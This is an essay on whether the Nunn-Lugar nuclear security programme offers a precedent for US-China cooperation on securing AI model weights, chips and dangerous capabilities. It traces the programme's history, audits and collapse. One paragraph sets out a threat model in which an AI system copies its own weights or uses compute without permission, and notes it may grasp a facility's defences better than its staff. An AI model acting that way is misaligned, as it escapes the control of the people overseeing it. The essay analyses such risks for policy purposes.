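# Cooperative Threat Reduction as a Precedent for Securing Dangerous AI Assets Among Rival States

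## The Nunn-Lugar programme and the AI assets it is compared with

Cooperative Threat Reduction is a United States programme, begun in 1991, that helped the states of the former Soviet Union guard, move and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It is better known as Nunn-Lugar, after its Senate sponsors, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. After four decades of preparing for war with the Soviet Union, the United States began paying to secure Soviet weapons, because a warhead that nobody controlled seemed more dangerous than one Moscow controlled.

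Some writers on AI point to the programme as a precedent for the United States and China. The two countries compete for the lead in AI and distrust each other, but neither wants the most dangerous systems to reach terrorists or criminals. Whether the precedent fits depends first on what the programme involved and what AI assets there would be to secure.

### What the United States feared in 1991

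In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow failed to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. The National Security Archive's *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (2016) reproduces a CIA list from that September which places 3,429 strategic (long-range) warheads outside Russia, in republics that were about to become separate countries. In December Dick Cheney, then US Secretary of Defense, said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons and kept control of 99 per cent of them, as many as 250 could still go missing. The Archive treats this as a prediction, and gives Nunn-Lugar much of the credit for the fact that no warhead leaked. But Cheney was speaking conditionally, so his figure is a poor baseline for measuring what the programme prevented, though it does show that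 even a 1 per cent failure rate would have mattered.

Nuclear material was a separate worry. A 1994 cable from the American embassy in Moscow explained that the Soviet system had protected it mainly by isolating sites and specialists and having the secret police watch everyone. Soviet facilities had few of the on-site protections that American ones had, so the material became less secure when the police state weakened. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, describes guards who went months without pay and in some cases deserted, and facilities where alarms and cameras stopped working because nobody had paid the electricity bill.

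Another danger was that unpaid weapons scientists might sell what they knew. In July 1993 Russia's minister of atomic energy told President Boris Yeltsin that staff at the weapons centres Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 had not received that month's salaries. Two years later a Russian parliamentarian wrote of nuclear specialists "driven to desperation". These letters show that the fear was sound and that conditions were, if anything, worse than American analysts believed. They cannot explain why Congress acted, because they postdate the American legislation and were internal to the Russian government.

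### What Congress allowed

Congress established the programme in the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, which began as a measure on transferring surplus tanks to NATO allies. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. In the Act's findings, Congress first noted that Gorbachev had asked for Western help in dismantling nuclear weapons. It then named three dangers: that the weapons would be divided among the successor states in an unsafe or destabilising way, that someone would seize, steal, sell or use them, and that weapons, components or know-how would leave Soviet territory.

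The law allowed the United States to help destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, transport, store, disable and safeguard them before their destruction, and set up verifiable safeguards against their spread. It treated weapons know-how as one of the dangers but included no specific measures for the people who had it. Congress added such measures in October 1992, in provisions now in the US Code as *Demilitarization of Former Soviet Union*. These authorised work to stop weapons expertise from being diverted. They also authorised research posts in the scientists' home countries to give them an alternative to emigrating.

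The 1991 Act created no new money. It let the President move up to $400 million out of existing defence accounts, and barred the use of funds that the military needed for training or major maintenance. It also came with strings. Before any aid could flow, the President had to certify that the recipient was committed to

- investing substantially in the dismantling from its own resources,
- forgoing military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed,
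- keeping fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction) and other parts of old warheads out of new ones,
- helping the United States to verify the destruction,
- complying with its arms control agreements, and
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities.

Congress required 15 days' notice before the administration committed any funds, and quarterly reports afterwards. A repayment clause let the President ask the recipient to reimburse the cost in oil, minerals or other goods. A collapsing government could accept such terms, but neither Beijing nor Washington seems likely to accept similar ones from the other today.

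### Assistance, funding and joint protection

The programme combined assistance, funding and joint protection of material, though each can be provided without the others. Assistance here means equipment, training and advice. Under the Act, it included help with planning and technical problems, preferably using American technology and technicians. Funding paid for work that the recipient could not afford. For joint protection, people from both countries worked at the same sites on the guards, barriers, seals, measurements and records that prevent or reveal theft. Specialists call this material protection, control and accounting.

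*Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing office, found no shortage of funds by July 1992, but most of the $400 million was not yet tied to any project. By then the two governments had mostly held talks, on an unprecedented scale, and reached several agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* puts the Defense Department's contribution at $300 million to $400 million a year from fiscal 1992 to 1998. A later count by the Congressional Research Service (2009) came to about $1.1 billion a year across three departments, with $683 million from Energy, $372 million from Defense and $63 million from State.

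Joint protection was the sensitive part. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, warned Yeltsin that the Americans meant to inventory all of Russia's nuclear weapons as a step towards controlling them. He also thought that some agreements could benefit both sides. So even though Russia had asked for help and badly needed it, it suspected that a partner offering to count its weapons was spying on them.

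The three elements do not apply equally well to AI. China can pay for its own security, which removes most of the case for funding. Assistance is easier to imagine, since one side could publish or pass on advice on defending a data centre. Joint protection would bring each state's people close to the other's secrets, and would probably arouse suspicion at least as strong as Primakov's.

### The AI assets, and whom they need protecting from

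"AI assets" here means model weights, compute and hazardous capabilities. They are very different kinds of thing.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with access can copy them as a file. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that whoever has the weights can use the model, modify it and remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge. Securing weights therefore means preventing unauthorised copying of the file. The threats include hackers, as well as employees who take bribes, believe that AI should be free to all, or come under pressure from officials while visiting a country with competing interests. Threat reduction eventually had to address insider threats too, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* mentions training for laboratory staff and better reliability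 checks on personnel. None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the file for anyone to download. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) gives DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5 as Chinese examples and gpt-oss and Gemma 4 as American ones.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Of the three assets, it is the most like a warhead, because a chip is a physical object in one place. Securing compute means knowing where the chips are and preventing smuggling. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Governments would license each sale, send inspectors to check that the chips are where the buyer declared them, and fit chips with functions that report their location and shut them down if they enter an unauthorised country.

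A hazardous capability is a model's ability to give serious help with mass harm, such as building a biological weapon or mounting a large cyberattack. Securing a capability means controlling what a model will do and for whom, because there is no object to lock up. Developers can do this by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening its users and watching for misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these safeguards with the checks that DNA synthesis companies run to catch orders for known pathogens. Even if a developer guarded its weights perfectly, people could still misuse the capability through its ordinary paid service. A competitor could also send that service many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation.

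The meaning of "securing" also depends on the adversary. Securing assets against thieves and terrorists is the case most like 1991, and the two states' interests overlap most clearly there.

Protecting AI assets from the rival state itself is a harder case. China's intelligence services are among the most capable thieves an American AI company could face, and American services presumably pose a similar threat to Chinese companies. A state that helps its rival design security measures also learns something about how to defeat them. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Nunn-Lugar as a reason to urge China to safeguard its chips. But it also argues that the great powers can deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and it includes the theft of model weights on its ladder of possible moves. A state that relies on being able to break into its rival's data centres has, at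 best, mixed incentives to help secure them.

The remaining adversary is the AI system itself, if it acts outside human control, for instance by copying its own weights to another machine or using compute without permission. Soviet storage sites had no equivalent, because plutonium cannot try to escape and the guards had to worry only about people. Security for an AI system must also restrict what the system itself can do, and the system may understand the facility's defences better than the people who run them.

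### How a precedent can teach

Whether such differences ruin the comparison depends on its purpose. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the early years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of such comparisons say the two technologies are too different, because AI has uses across the economy, is built mostly by private companies, changes quickly and is hard to detect. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials found in a few places, whereas a trained model is software that companies have commercial reasons to spread.

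Hatz replies that these objections count mainly against copying a policy directly, which requires close similarity. Most of the 43 works use the nuclear record differently. Some take concepts from it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, rework mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", their name for deterrence by sabotage. Others draw warnings from it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have placed atomic energy under international control, as an attempt to lock in the American lead, so anyone drafting an AI agreement should expect a rival to suspect the same motive. Still others use history to widen the range of options people will discuss, on the grounds that bold proposals for AI are at least not absurd if statesmen could seriously debate giving up the bomb to an international body.

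This seems right, but the looser uses also provide weaker evidence. Almost any episode can suggest a concept or stretch the imagination, but that doesn't help a government judge whether a policy will work. Warnings also depend on similarity more than they appear to. The Baruch Plan is a useful warning about AI only if the conditions that made it fail, one side's lead and the other's suspicion of it, are present again.

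Copying Nunn-Lugar would mean that one state pays for and helps to staff the security of the other's AI laboratories. The programme also illustrates the concept that helping a rival to guard something can be a form of self-defence. It serves as a warning about how such a programme ends, since the Russian one depended on political goodwill and stopped when that ran out. Simply knowing that American taxpayers once paid to protect warheads built to destroy American cities probably helps to widen the options under consideration.

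The literature has so far made little of this precedent. Hatz's chapter never mentions Nunn-Lugar in its text or references. It discusses the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the big arms control treaties instead. Two of the 43 works come close to the subject. Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety is the nearest, though it compares particular technologies and does not assess the programme as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Nunn-Lugar in one sentence and draw the lesson for China in the next. They propose only "urging" China to look after its chips, whereas Nunn-Lugar provided money, equipment and people. Hatz's summaries of the other 41 works give no sign of a longer discussion, although a summary could easily omit one.

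### The conditions of 1991

At least five circumstances made the Nunn-Lugar programme possible. If nobody has closely tested the comparison with AI assets, a test should begin with those circumstances.

Gorbachev asked for help, and both sides feared a stolen warhead, which would have threatened Moscow as much as Washington. There are signs of a similar overlap on AI. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security institute in Beijing, lists loss of control over advanced systems, biosecurity and help to terrorist organisations among the risks that China and the United States share. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose talks on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts ask whether, and under what conditions, the two governments could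 coordinate against misuse by third parties. These are scholars' views, however, and cooperation depends on whether the two governments fear such misuse enough to act on it and fear it more than they fear each other.

American money gave the United States leverage because Russia could not pay its guards or its physicists. Neither China nor the United States needs money in this way. It is an open question whether one of them wants something else, such as technical knowledge or reassurance, that the other could safely give.

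The weapons covered by the Nunn-Lugar programme could be counted. The CIA could list warheads by location, and inspectors could watch a missile being cut up. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that nuclear-style governance might suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire, and has physical assets that can be monitored. Chips may meet these conditions. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems of checking chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors learned to manage. Model weights are harder to account for because a stolen copy leaves the original in place, and it is unclear how much of the problem counting chips would cover.

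The warheads and laboratories covered by the Nunn-Lugar programme belonged to states, so Yeltsin's government could make commitments about its own. Most frontier models, the most capable at a given time, belong to companies with shareholders, trade secrets and customers. It is unclear whether rival governments could promise each other access to models they do not own, or even information about them.

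Washington and Moscow also consented repeatedly. Congress had to keep voting the money, the President had to keep certifying the recipients, and Moscow had to keep letting Americans in while its own intelligence chief had doubts about their motives. It is an open question whether any arrangement could win that consent from the United States and China and then keep it through a crisis over Taiwan or a change of president.

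## What the programme did in Russia and why it ended there

For every fence, camera and seal the United States paid for in Russia, Russia had to let the Americans in, accept their design, sign the contract, and let them back in to check that the equipment worked. These approvals depended on broader consent in Washington and Moscow. When that consent broke down in 2013 and 2014, work stopped at sites where upgrades were unfinished.

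### One upgrade, from survey to upkeep

Mayak, a nuclear complex in the closed city of Ozersk in the Urals, stored about 30 tonnes of plutonium in 1994. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) records that Mayak's security upgrade took roughly thirteen years and that several agreements had to come first. In June 1992 Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed the umbrella agreement, which set the legal terms for the whole programme. A narrower agreement on nuclear material followed in September 1993 and provided $10 million. In January 1995 the two sides added $20 million and chose five sites, including Mayak. But Russia was so reluctant to open facilities with highly enriched uranium that the partners had spent only $1.5 million by mid-1995.

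Surveys of the five sites could not begin until June 1995, when the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, signed a joint statement allowing them. This was 21 months after the agreement on nuclear material, longer than most AI models stay at the frontier. The two countries' weapons laboratories moved faster when they dealt with each other directly. They signed pilot agreements in June 1994 and were demonstrating finished upgrades at two Russian institutes by February 1995.

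The design followed the survey. The Congressional Research Service describes two phases of work. In the first, workers installed hardened doors and windows, locks, perimeter fences and movable barriers at the gates to slow intruders down. The second phase varied by site. It could include sensors, a central alarm station or electronic access controls, and some sites also moved their guards or gathered scattered material into fewer buildings.

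Teams from the US Energy Department's national laboratories worked out what each site needed and carried out the upgrades. Besides barriers, they supplied seals that show whether a container has been opened, and measuring equipment and databases for tracking how much material a site had and where. Each job needed a contract. In two cases described in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), the two sides had agreed on the terms, but Russia ended the cooperation before it signed. At one unnamed site, the Americans had committed $1 million to move the guards' building so that guards could respond more quickly, and $300,000 for new software for the alarm station and other systems.

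US Defense Department contracting rules require a recipient to let Americans confirm that installed equipment works and that the recipient is using it correctly. Checks on Energy Department projects were weaker. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 2001 audit, found that the department had no way to check periodically that its systems still worked. A monitoring project began in 2004, but its stated goal covered only sites outside Rosatom, the state body that runs Russia's nuclear weapons complex.

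Training and upkeep came last, and auditors raised them repeatedly. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reported better security at Russian sites but questioned whether the improvements would last. The Energy Department rated each site on seven elements of upkeep, including written procedures, staff training, spare parts, knowledge of security costs and tests of the site's own defences. GAO later compared two rounds of these ratings for 25 sites, the first reported in 2010 and the second mostly from 2012 to 2014. The number of high ratings had risen by about half and the number of low ratings had fallen by about half, though many sites still scored low on some elements.

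The Energy Department announced in November 2008 that the upgrades at Mayak were complete. Warhead storage sites had been even harder to enter. For several years Russia would not tell the Americans how many of these sites needed work, or let them visit to design it. Agreements in February 2003 gave them some access, and the two American departments finished the upgrades by the end of 2008. But Russia never let the programme into major facilities that had produced material for weapons in three closed cities.

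### Equipment instead of cash

Most of the help reached Russia as goods and contracted work. The first delivery, in July 1992, was 200 sets of armoured blankets from US Army depots in Europe, to protect warheads from attack in transit. A sample Soviet railcar went to Sandia National Laboratory in New Mexico, where engineers developed a conversion kit to make such cars more secure. Later the programme supplied more than 26,000 containers for material from dismantled warheads.

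The United States had good reasons not to hand over cash. Congress had made American verification a condition of the aid, and inspecting a fence or counting containers is much easier than following a payment through a Russian ministry. Senator Nunn had also argued in 1991 that the Soviet Union was short of technology as well as money.

Some of the money that was paid out may have been misused. In May 2005 Swiss authorities arrested Yevgeny Adamov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, on American charges of diverting $9 million from an Energy Department nuclear security project. A Russian court later convicted him of fraud, but his prison sentence was eventually suspended. Three months after the arrest, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) examined how the Energy Department made sure that contractors did the promised work and were paid, and called for better controls on some projects.

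American firms and laboratories also needed legal protection in Russia, because an accident at a nuclear or chemical site could lead to enormous claims. The umbrella agreement protected the donor and its personnel from liability and exempted the aid from Russian taxes. In 2002 the G8 governments launched a wider partnership, with up to $20 billion over ten years, and adopted much the same terms. According to the Congressional Research Service, these guarantees were key to persuading new donors to join.

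The tax exemption did not always work. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an audit from 2000, found that some of the money for nuclear security had been spent on Russian taxes. By then Russia had a new law on foreign aid with its own rules on exemptions. If American engineers ever worked in a Chinese data centre, or Chinese engineers in an American one, their governments would have to negotiate terms like these before the work began.

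### Civilian work for weapons scientists

Better fences could not secure what weapons scientists knew. In February 1992 US Secretary of State James Baker visited the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70. Its managers told him that the average employee earned $15 a month, and gave him a list of civilian products they could make with American investment.

That November the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia agreed to establish the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research. A second centre opened in Ukraine, initially funded by the United States, Canada and Sweden. Russia's parliament never ratified the agreement on the Moscow centre, so it operated provisionally from March 1994.

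Estimates of how many people the Moscow centre reached vary widely. The Congressional Research Service reports more than 70,000 former weapons scientists and $836.5 million in grants, about $220 million of it American. Budjeryn and colleagues report more than 30,000 scientists and over $1 billion in spending. That works out at about $12,000 per scientist on the first count and $33,000 on the second. Either was a large sum for people who had been earning $15 a month, but the gap between the counts suggests that nobody kept a careful definition of who qualified.

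From 1994 the Energy Department ran its own programme pairing Russian weapons scientists with American laboratories and companies. The department hoped the projects would become commercially self-supporting, but in 1999 GAO found that none had yet done so. American weapons laboratories had spent nearly half of the money, and Russian institutes had received only about a third after taxes and other charges. Congress responded by capping the American laboratories' share at 35 per cent. In 2007 GAO found that the department had also overstated how many weapons scientists it supported and how many long-term jobs it had created.

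The grants were probably more useful as stopgap income than as a route to new careers. No one knows whether they stopped anyone from selling secrets. Russia's interest faded as its finances improved, and President Dmitry Medvedev announced in August 2010 that the country would leave the Moscow centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan. AI companies pay their researchers far too well for grants on this scale to matter, so this part of the programme is of little use as a model, at least for the companies' own staff.

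### What it cost and what it counted

The Defense Department's budget for the programme rose after Russia's financial crisis of August 1998, from $382 million that year to $440 million in 1999 and $475.5 million in 2000. The Energy Department's separate budget for protecting nuclear material rose from $137 million in 1998 to $152 million in 1999. The Congressional Research Service puts the annual total for all departments at about $1.65 billion by fiscal 2013, up from about $1.1 billion in the previous decade, but much of the money was by then going to other parts of the world. The total then fell to $1.59 billion in 2014 and $1.25 billion in 2015.

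The amounts for securing sites in Russia are easier to isolate for the later years. The table shows totals calculated from Congressional Research Service figures, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Warhead sites and naval fuel sites | Weapons-complex and civilian material sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 244 | 147 | 391 |
| 2008 | 183 | 133 | 316 |
| 2009 | 81 | 92 | 173 |
| 2010 | 98 | 135 | 233 |
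| 2011 | 95 | 146 | 242 |
| 2012 | 93 | 140 | 233 |

Some of the civilian sites were in other former Soviet states, and the 2012 total leaves out a Defense Department share of probably less than $10 million. Spending was high in 2007 and 2008 because George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had agreed at a summit in Bratislava in February 2005 to speed up the work and finish it by the end of 2008. Spending rose again after 2009, mainly because the United States was paying for continuing training and maintenance as well as new equipment.

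Estimates of the overall cost depend on what they include. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) reports that the United States had committed more than $1.8 billion since 1992 to security at Russian nuclear, biological and chemical sites. For nuclear material alone, GAO gives more than $1 billion for projects at Russian material sites, while Budjeryn and colleagues estimate about $4 billion across the former Soviet Union by 2012. Destroying missiles, bombers and submarines in Russia cost about another $1.8 billion.

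The best-known tally of the programme's work is the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the Defense Department's share of the programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation identifies the figures for 31 May 2013 as the final update.

| | Stock around 1994 | Done by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
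| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Ballistic missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 | 194 |

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also counted 24 warhead storage sites with better security and 616 train shipments of warheads. The Energy Department's separate, longer list included 39 Russian navy warhead sites, 11 navy fuel sites, 25 Strategic Rocket Forces sites, and nine sites under the defence ministry directorate responsible for warheads. But most of Russia's weapons-usable material was elsewhere. Rosatom's weapons complex held around 500 tonnes, compared with about 60 at the naval sites.

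### What the tallies leave out

The scorecard reports 82 per cent progress on warheads measured against the 2018 target, which is 57 per cent measured against the 1994 stock. A "deactivated" warhead is no longer deployed, but Russia may still keep it in storage. Arms control treaties required many of these reductions anyway, so the scorecard doesn't show how many warheads Russia would have retired without American help. But the promise of that help was part of what persuaded Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up their warheads.

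Counts of upgraded buildings have a different weakness, because they give every building equal weight. By February 2000 the Energy Department had installed security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings that it thought needed them, but GAO found that most of the 113 contained only small amounts of weapons-usable material. The easiest buildings to enter were often not the most important ones. Progress was still uneven a decade later, when the Obama administration was trying to secure vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years (Bunn, 2010, *Securing the Bomb 2010*). In Russia the department upgraded 32 buildings at three sites between April 2009 and December 2013, 11 short of its target, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 36*.

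The programme's effect on theft is hard to measure, above all because a prevented theft leaves no record. If nobody stole plutonium from a site after 2008, the new fence may have deterred a thief, or no thief may ever have tried. Guards were also being paid again as Russia's economy recovered, and no tally separates that effect from the effect of American equipment. William Tobey, who helped run the Energy Department's nonproliferation work from 2006 to 2009, counts about two dozen seizures worldwide of weapons-grade material outside authorised control, over roughly as many years. Each seizure shows that security failed somewhere, but a year without seizures could mean either that there were no thefts or that nobody caught the thieves.

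Tests of the defences are better evidence, and there were some. In September 2003 the weapons laboratory at Sarov ran an exercise to test its whole upgraded system, including the transport of nuclear material by rail and road, while American observers watched. A security programme for AI would also struggle to show that it had prevented thefts, and it would have more trouble detecting those that did happen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Its managers would therefore have even more reason to pay for mock attacks and to judge the programme by the results rather than by the number of data centres fitted with alarms.

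### Whether the aid paid for new weapons

Some American critics made the more basic objection that if the United States paid to dismantle Russia's old weapons, Russia could spend what it saved on new ones. The 1991 Act's conditions on dismantling costs and military modernisation suggest that Congress had worried about this from the start.

In the early 1990s Russia would probably not have paid for new warhead storage itself, which weakens the usual objection that aid only frees money the recipient would otherwise have spent on the same thing. In October 1991 Mikhailov, then a deputy minister, told Americans that the new storage needed to dismantle 15,000 warheads would cost $2 billion, and urged Congress to provide $400 million. A few months later Russian negotiators said the lack of storage was the main obstacle to dismantling. Without help, Russia would most likely have left the warheads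 where they were.

Defenders sometimes also reply that the aid was sent as goods instead of cash, but this answers only half of the charge. Although goods are harder for officials to steal or divert to other uses, a government that would have built a fence anyway still saves the money when it is given one.

The charge became more plausible as Russia's economy recovered. By 2012 the country could afford much of the work and, according to some observers, was more than willing to pay for it, so some of the later American money probably did replace Russian money. But American funding also gave the United States regular access to the sites, which Russian spending would not have provided.

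The charge would apply in full to China from the start, because China does not need the money. Any American payment for guarding its data centres would leave it with more to spend on chips. Advice, standards and warnings about threats are easier to defend against this charge, although they can still save the other side some effort.

### How consent ran out

The certifications that Congress required from the President could interrupt the programme in any year. In December 1991 a Defense Department lawyer, Jack Beard, proposed a way for the administration to meet the requirement, which kept the programme funded for about a decade. In April 2002 President George W. Bush could not certify that Russia was complying with its existing agreements, and all new projects there stopped. The Congressional Research Service (2009) lists the extent of the President's power to waive the conditions among the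 long-running disputes over the programme. Congress dropped the certifications in 2007.

The recipients could withdraw as well. After Alexander Lukashenko became president of Belarus in July 1994, the country grew less cooperative, and its projects had collapsed by 1997. Kazakhstan's umbrella agreement lapsed at the end of 2000, and the two governments did not renew it until July 2002.

The agreement with Russia was for seven years, and the two governments extended it until June 2013. In mid-2012 the United States offered another extension on mostly the same terms, but Russia announced that October that it did not want one. The terms dated from a time when Russia could not pay for its own security, and Russian officials no longer wanted American contractors inside sensitive military sites, even if refusing them meant losing American funding. They also objected that the Americans had extensive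 access to Russian facilities and forces but offered Russia nothing similar.

Some American analysts thought Russia's objections over access had some merit. But the United States had limited room to compromise, because its contracting rules required it to inspect what it had paid for. Russian secrecy had also delayed projects and reduced support for the programme in Washington. So the dispute over access had been reducing goodwill on both sides for years before the agreement expired.

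In June 2013 the two governments signed a narrower protocol under a 2003 multilateral agreement that European donors had been using. Russia's defence ministry did not take part, which ended joint work on destroying missiles and on moving and storing warheads. Work on chemical weapons also stopped. A separate exchange on warhead security had lapsed years earlier. The Energy Department expected its projects with Rosatom to continue, and they did for a while.

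Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 ended most of the remaining cooperation. In March Washington suspended several joint working groups, including one on nuclear security, though existing projects with Rosatom continued. In November Russia told the United States that it would approve no new nuclear security projects for 2015, and in December it stopped cooperation at most of its weapons and civilian nuclear sites. GAO links the decision to the American sanctions over Ukraine.

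Congress also largely barred the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from funding new work in Russia, starting with the appropriations act for fiscal 2015 and repeating the ban in later acts. At first the Secretary of Energy could waive the ban by telling Congress that a project served the national interest. From fiscal 2017 a waiver also required an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the Secretaries of Defense and State. No secretary had issued a waiver by early 2020.

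The conflict over Ukraine therefore only partly explains why the programme ended. Russia had refused to renew the main agreement more than a year before it took Crimea, when relations were cool but functioning. By then it was richer and resented being an aid recipient whose facilities were open to foreign inspection. If the United States had similarly one-sided access to Chinese AI facilities, China would have the same grievance from the start, although Russia took twenty years to act on it.

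Equal terms would help, but the Russian record suggests they would not be enough. In September 2013 the US energy secretary and the head of Rosatom signed an agreement on joint nuclear research, meant to open laboratories and facilities in both countries to wider cooperation. Neither side was a donor under the agreement, but Russia still suspended it in October 2016.

### What outlasted the cooperation

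American threat reduction work continued in other countries. By 2013 the Defense Department was spending about as much outside the former Soviet Union as inside it, and securing biological laboratories made up most of its threat reduction budget request for fiscal 2016. Ukraine is one current recipient, and GAO's *Ukraine* (2025) describes security upgrades at its nuclear facilities, training for nuclear incidents and efforts against smuggling. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that Congress provided $161.3 million for the Energy Department's part of this work after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. GAO wanted a better assessment of fraud risks and firmer plans for handing the work over, and its auditors had found the same problems earlier in Russia.

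The programme has little prospect of returning to Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the nuclear powers as investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

The most durable gains are those Russia could not easily undo. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan still have no nuclear weapons. The programme destroyed submarines and silos, and Russia's last three reactors making weapons-grade plutonium shut down between 2008 and 2010. Under a separate commercial deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for some 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. AI offers few comparable gains. A government could watch a company delete a model's weights and still not know whether another copy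 existed. Destroying chips would be harder to undo, but neither rival is likely to volunteer to do it.

Physical security at the Russian sites has probably lasted in part. Experts outside government told GAO that the sites had likely kept up their defences against outsiders. They were more worried about theft by insiders, which Russian managers had given less attention even while the Americans were there. Some of the cameras and monitoring equipment from the early years were obsolete by 2014. Opinions differed on whether Russia had replaced the lost American money, and a few people feared that security would be among the first things sites cut in a recession.

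The United States almost immediately lost the ability to observe conditions at the sites first-hand. Its most recent direct assessments date mainly from 2014 or earlier. When GAO asked to interview Russian officials and site representatives for its 2020 report, the Russian government refused.

A small part of the cooperation continued after the break. American specialists kept working with Rostekhnadzor, Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, because the Energy Department's nuclear security agency considered exchanges of good practice mutually beneficial and therefore not "assistance" under the ban. The project gave technical support for 11 Russian regulations, including rules on assessing the weaknesses of nuclear sites and of material in transit. But because Americans almost never visited the sites, the specialists could not tell how many sites followed the new rules.

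## Participants' accounts of US–China nuclear security cooperation

In the 1990s the United States also tried nuclear security cooperation with China, a rival with a growing economy and a government in firm control. That effort is the closest historical test of whether such cooperation can work with a state that is not collapsing.

Nearly all the testimony comes from Americans who took part. The fullest account is Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, from 1986 to 1997, and helped to start the exchanges. He writes as an advocate. He thinks that the cooperation was right, that politics in Washington wrecked it, and that Americans underrate what China achieved on its own. Some of the events he describes took place more than forty years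 ago, and he reports Chinese motives second-hand. Two colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories described the programme similarly in the late 1990s, but they had also worked on it.

### First contacts and approval

In July 1978 a delegation of Chinese scientists toured Los Alamos. The delegation included Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who knew a Los Alamos scientist from their time as young researchers in Copenhagen. Yang also had close ties to the builders of China's bomb, which became clear in the West only when his obituary appeared in 2022. Over the next fifteen years he arranged many of the visits between the American and Chinese weapons programmes.

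In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He brought back rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. He also relayed a Chinese request for permissive action links, the code locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, but the US government turned it down. Five more Americans visited the site in 1990. Three of them worked on foreign intelligence, and Hecker says the Chinese knew that only the other two were weapons scientists. When Chinese weapons officials asked in February 1994 to see the Nevada test site in return, the Energy Department refused. American visitors were therefore gathering intelligence in China, apparently with their hosts' tolerance, years before Congress accused China of abusing such contacts.

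Civilian cooperation took place alongside these visits. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, and American laboratories began training its specialists to measure and account for nuclear material. By July 1994 five of these specialists had completed long stays in the United States. They later set up accounting programmes at China's first two nuclear power plants.

Hecker first travelled to China in March 1994, two years after his first visits to Russia's weapons laboratories, and expected to find similar turmoil. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre near Beijing, he found lax or nonexistent security practices, but no sign that older controls were breaking down as they were in Russia. China had never built modern controls because its specialists had worked in isolation and lacked the expertise.

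Los Alamos then sent the Energy Department a paper proposing cooperation, and in late July Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, wrote to ask the department to set up scientific exchanges. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Nancy Prindle, 1998) dates the programme from Einhorn's letter, but Hecker objects that it grew out of more than a decade of visits. Specialists call this lab-to-lab cooperation because the two states' weapons laboratories deal directly with each other, with their governments' approval.

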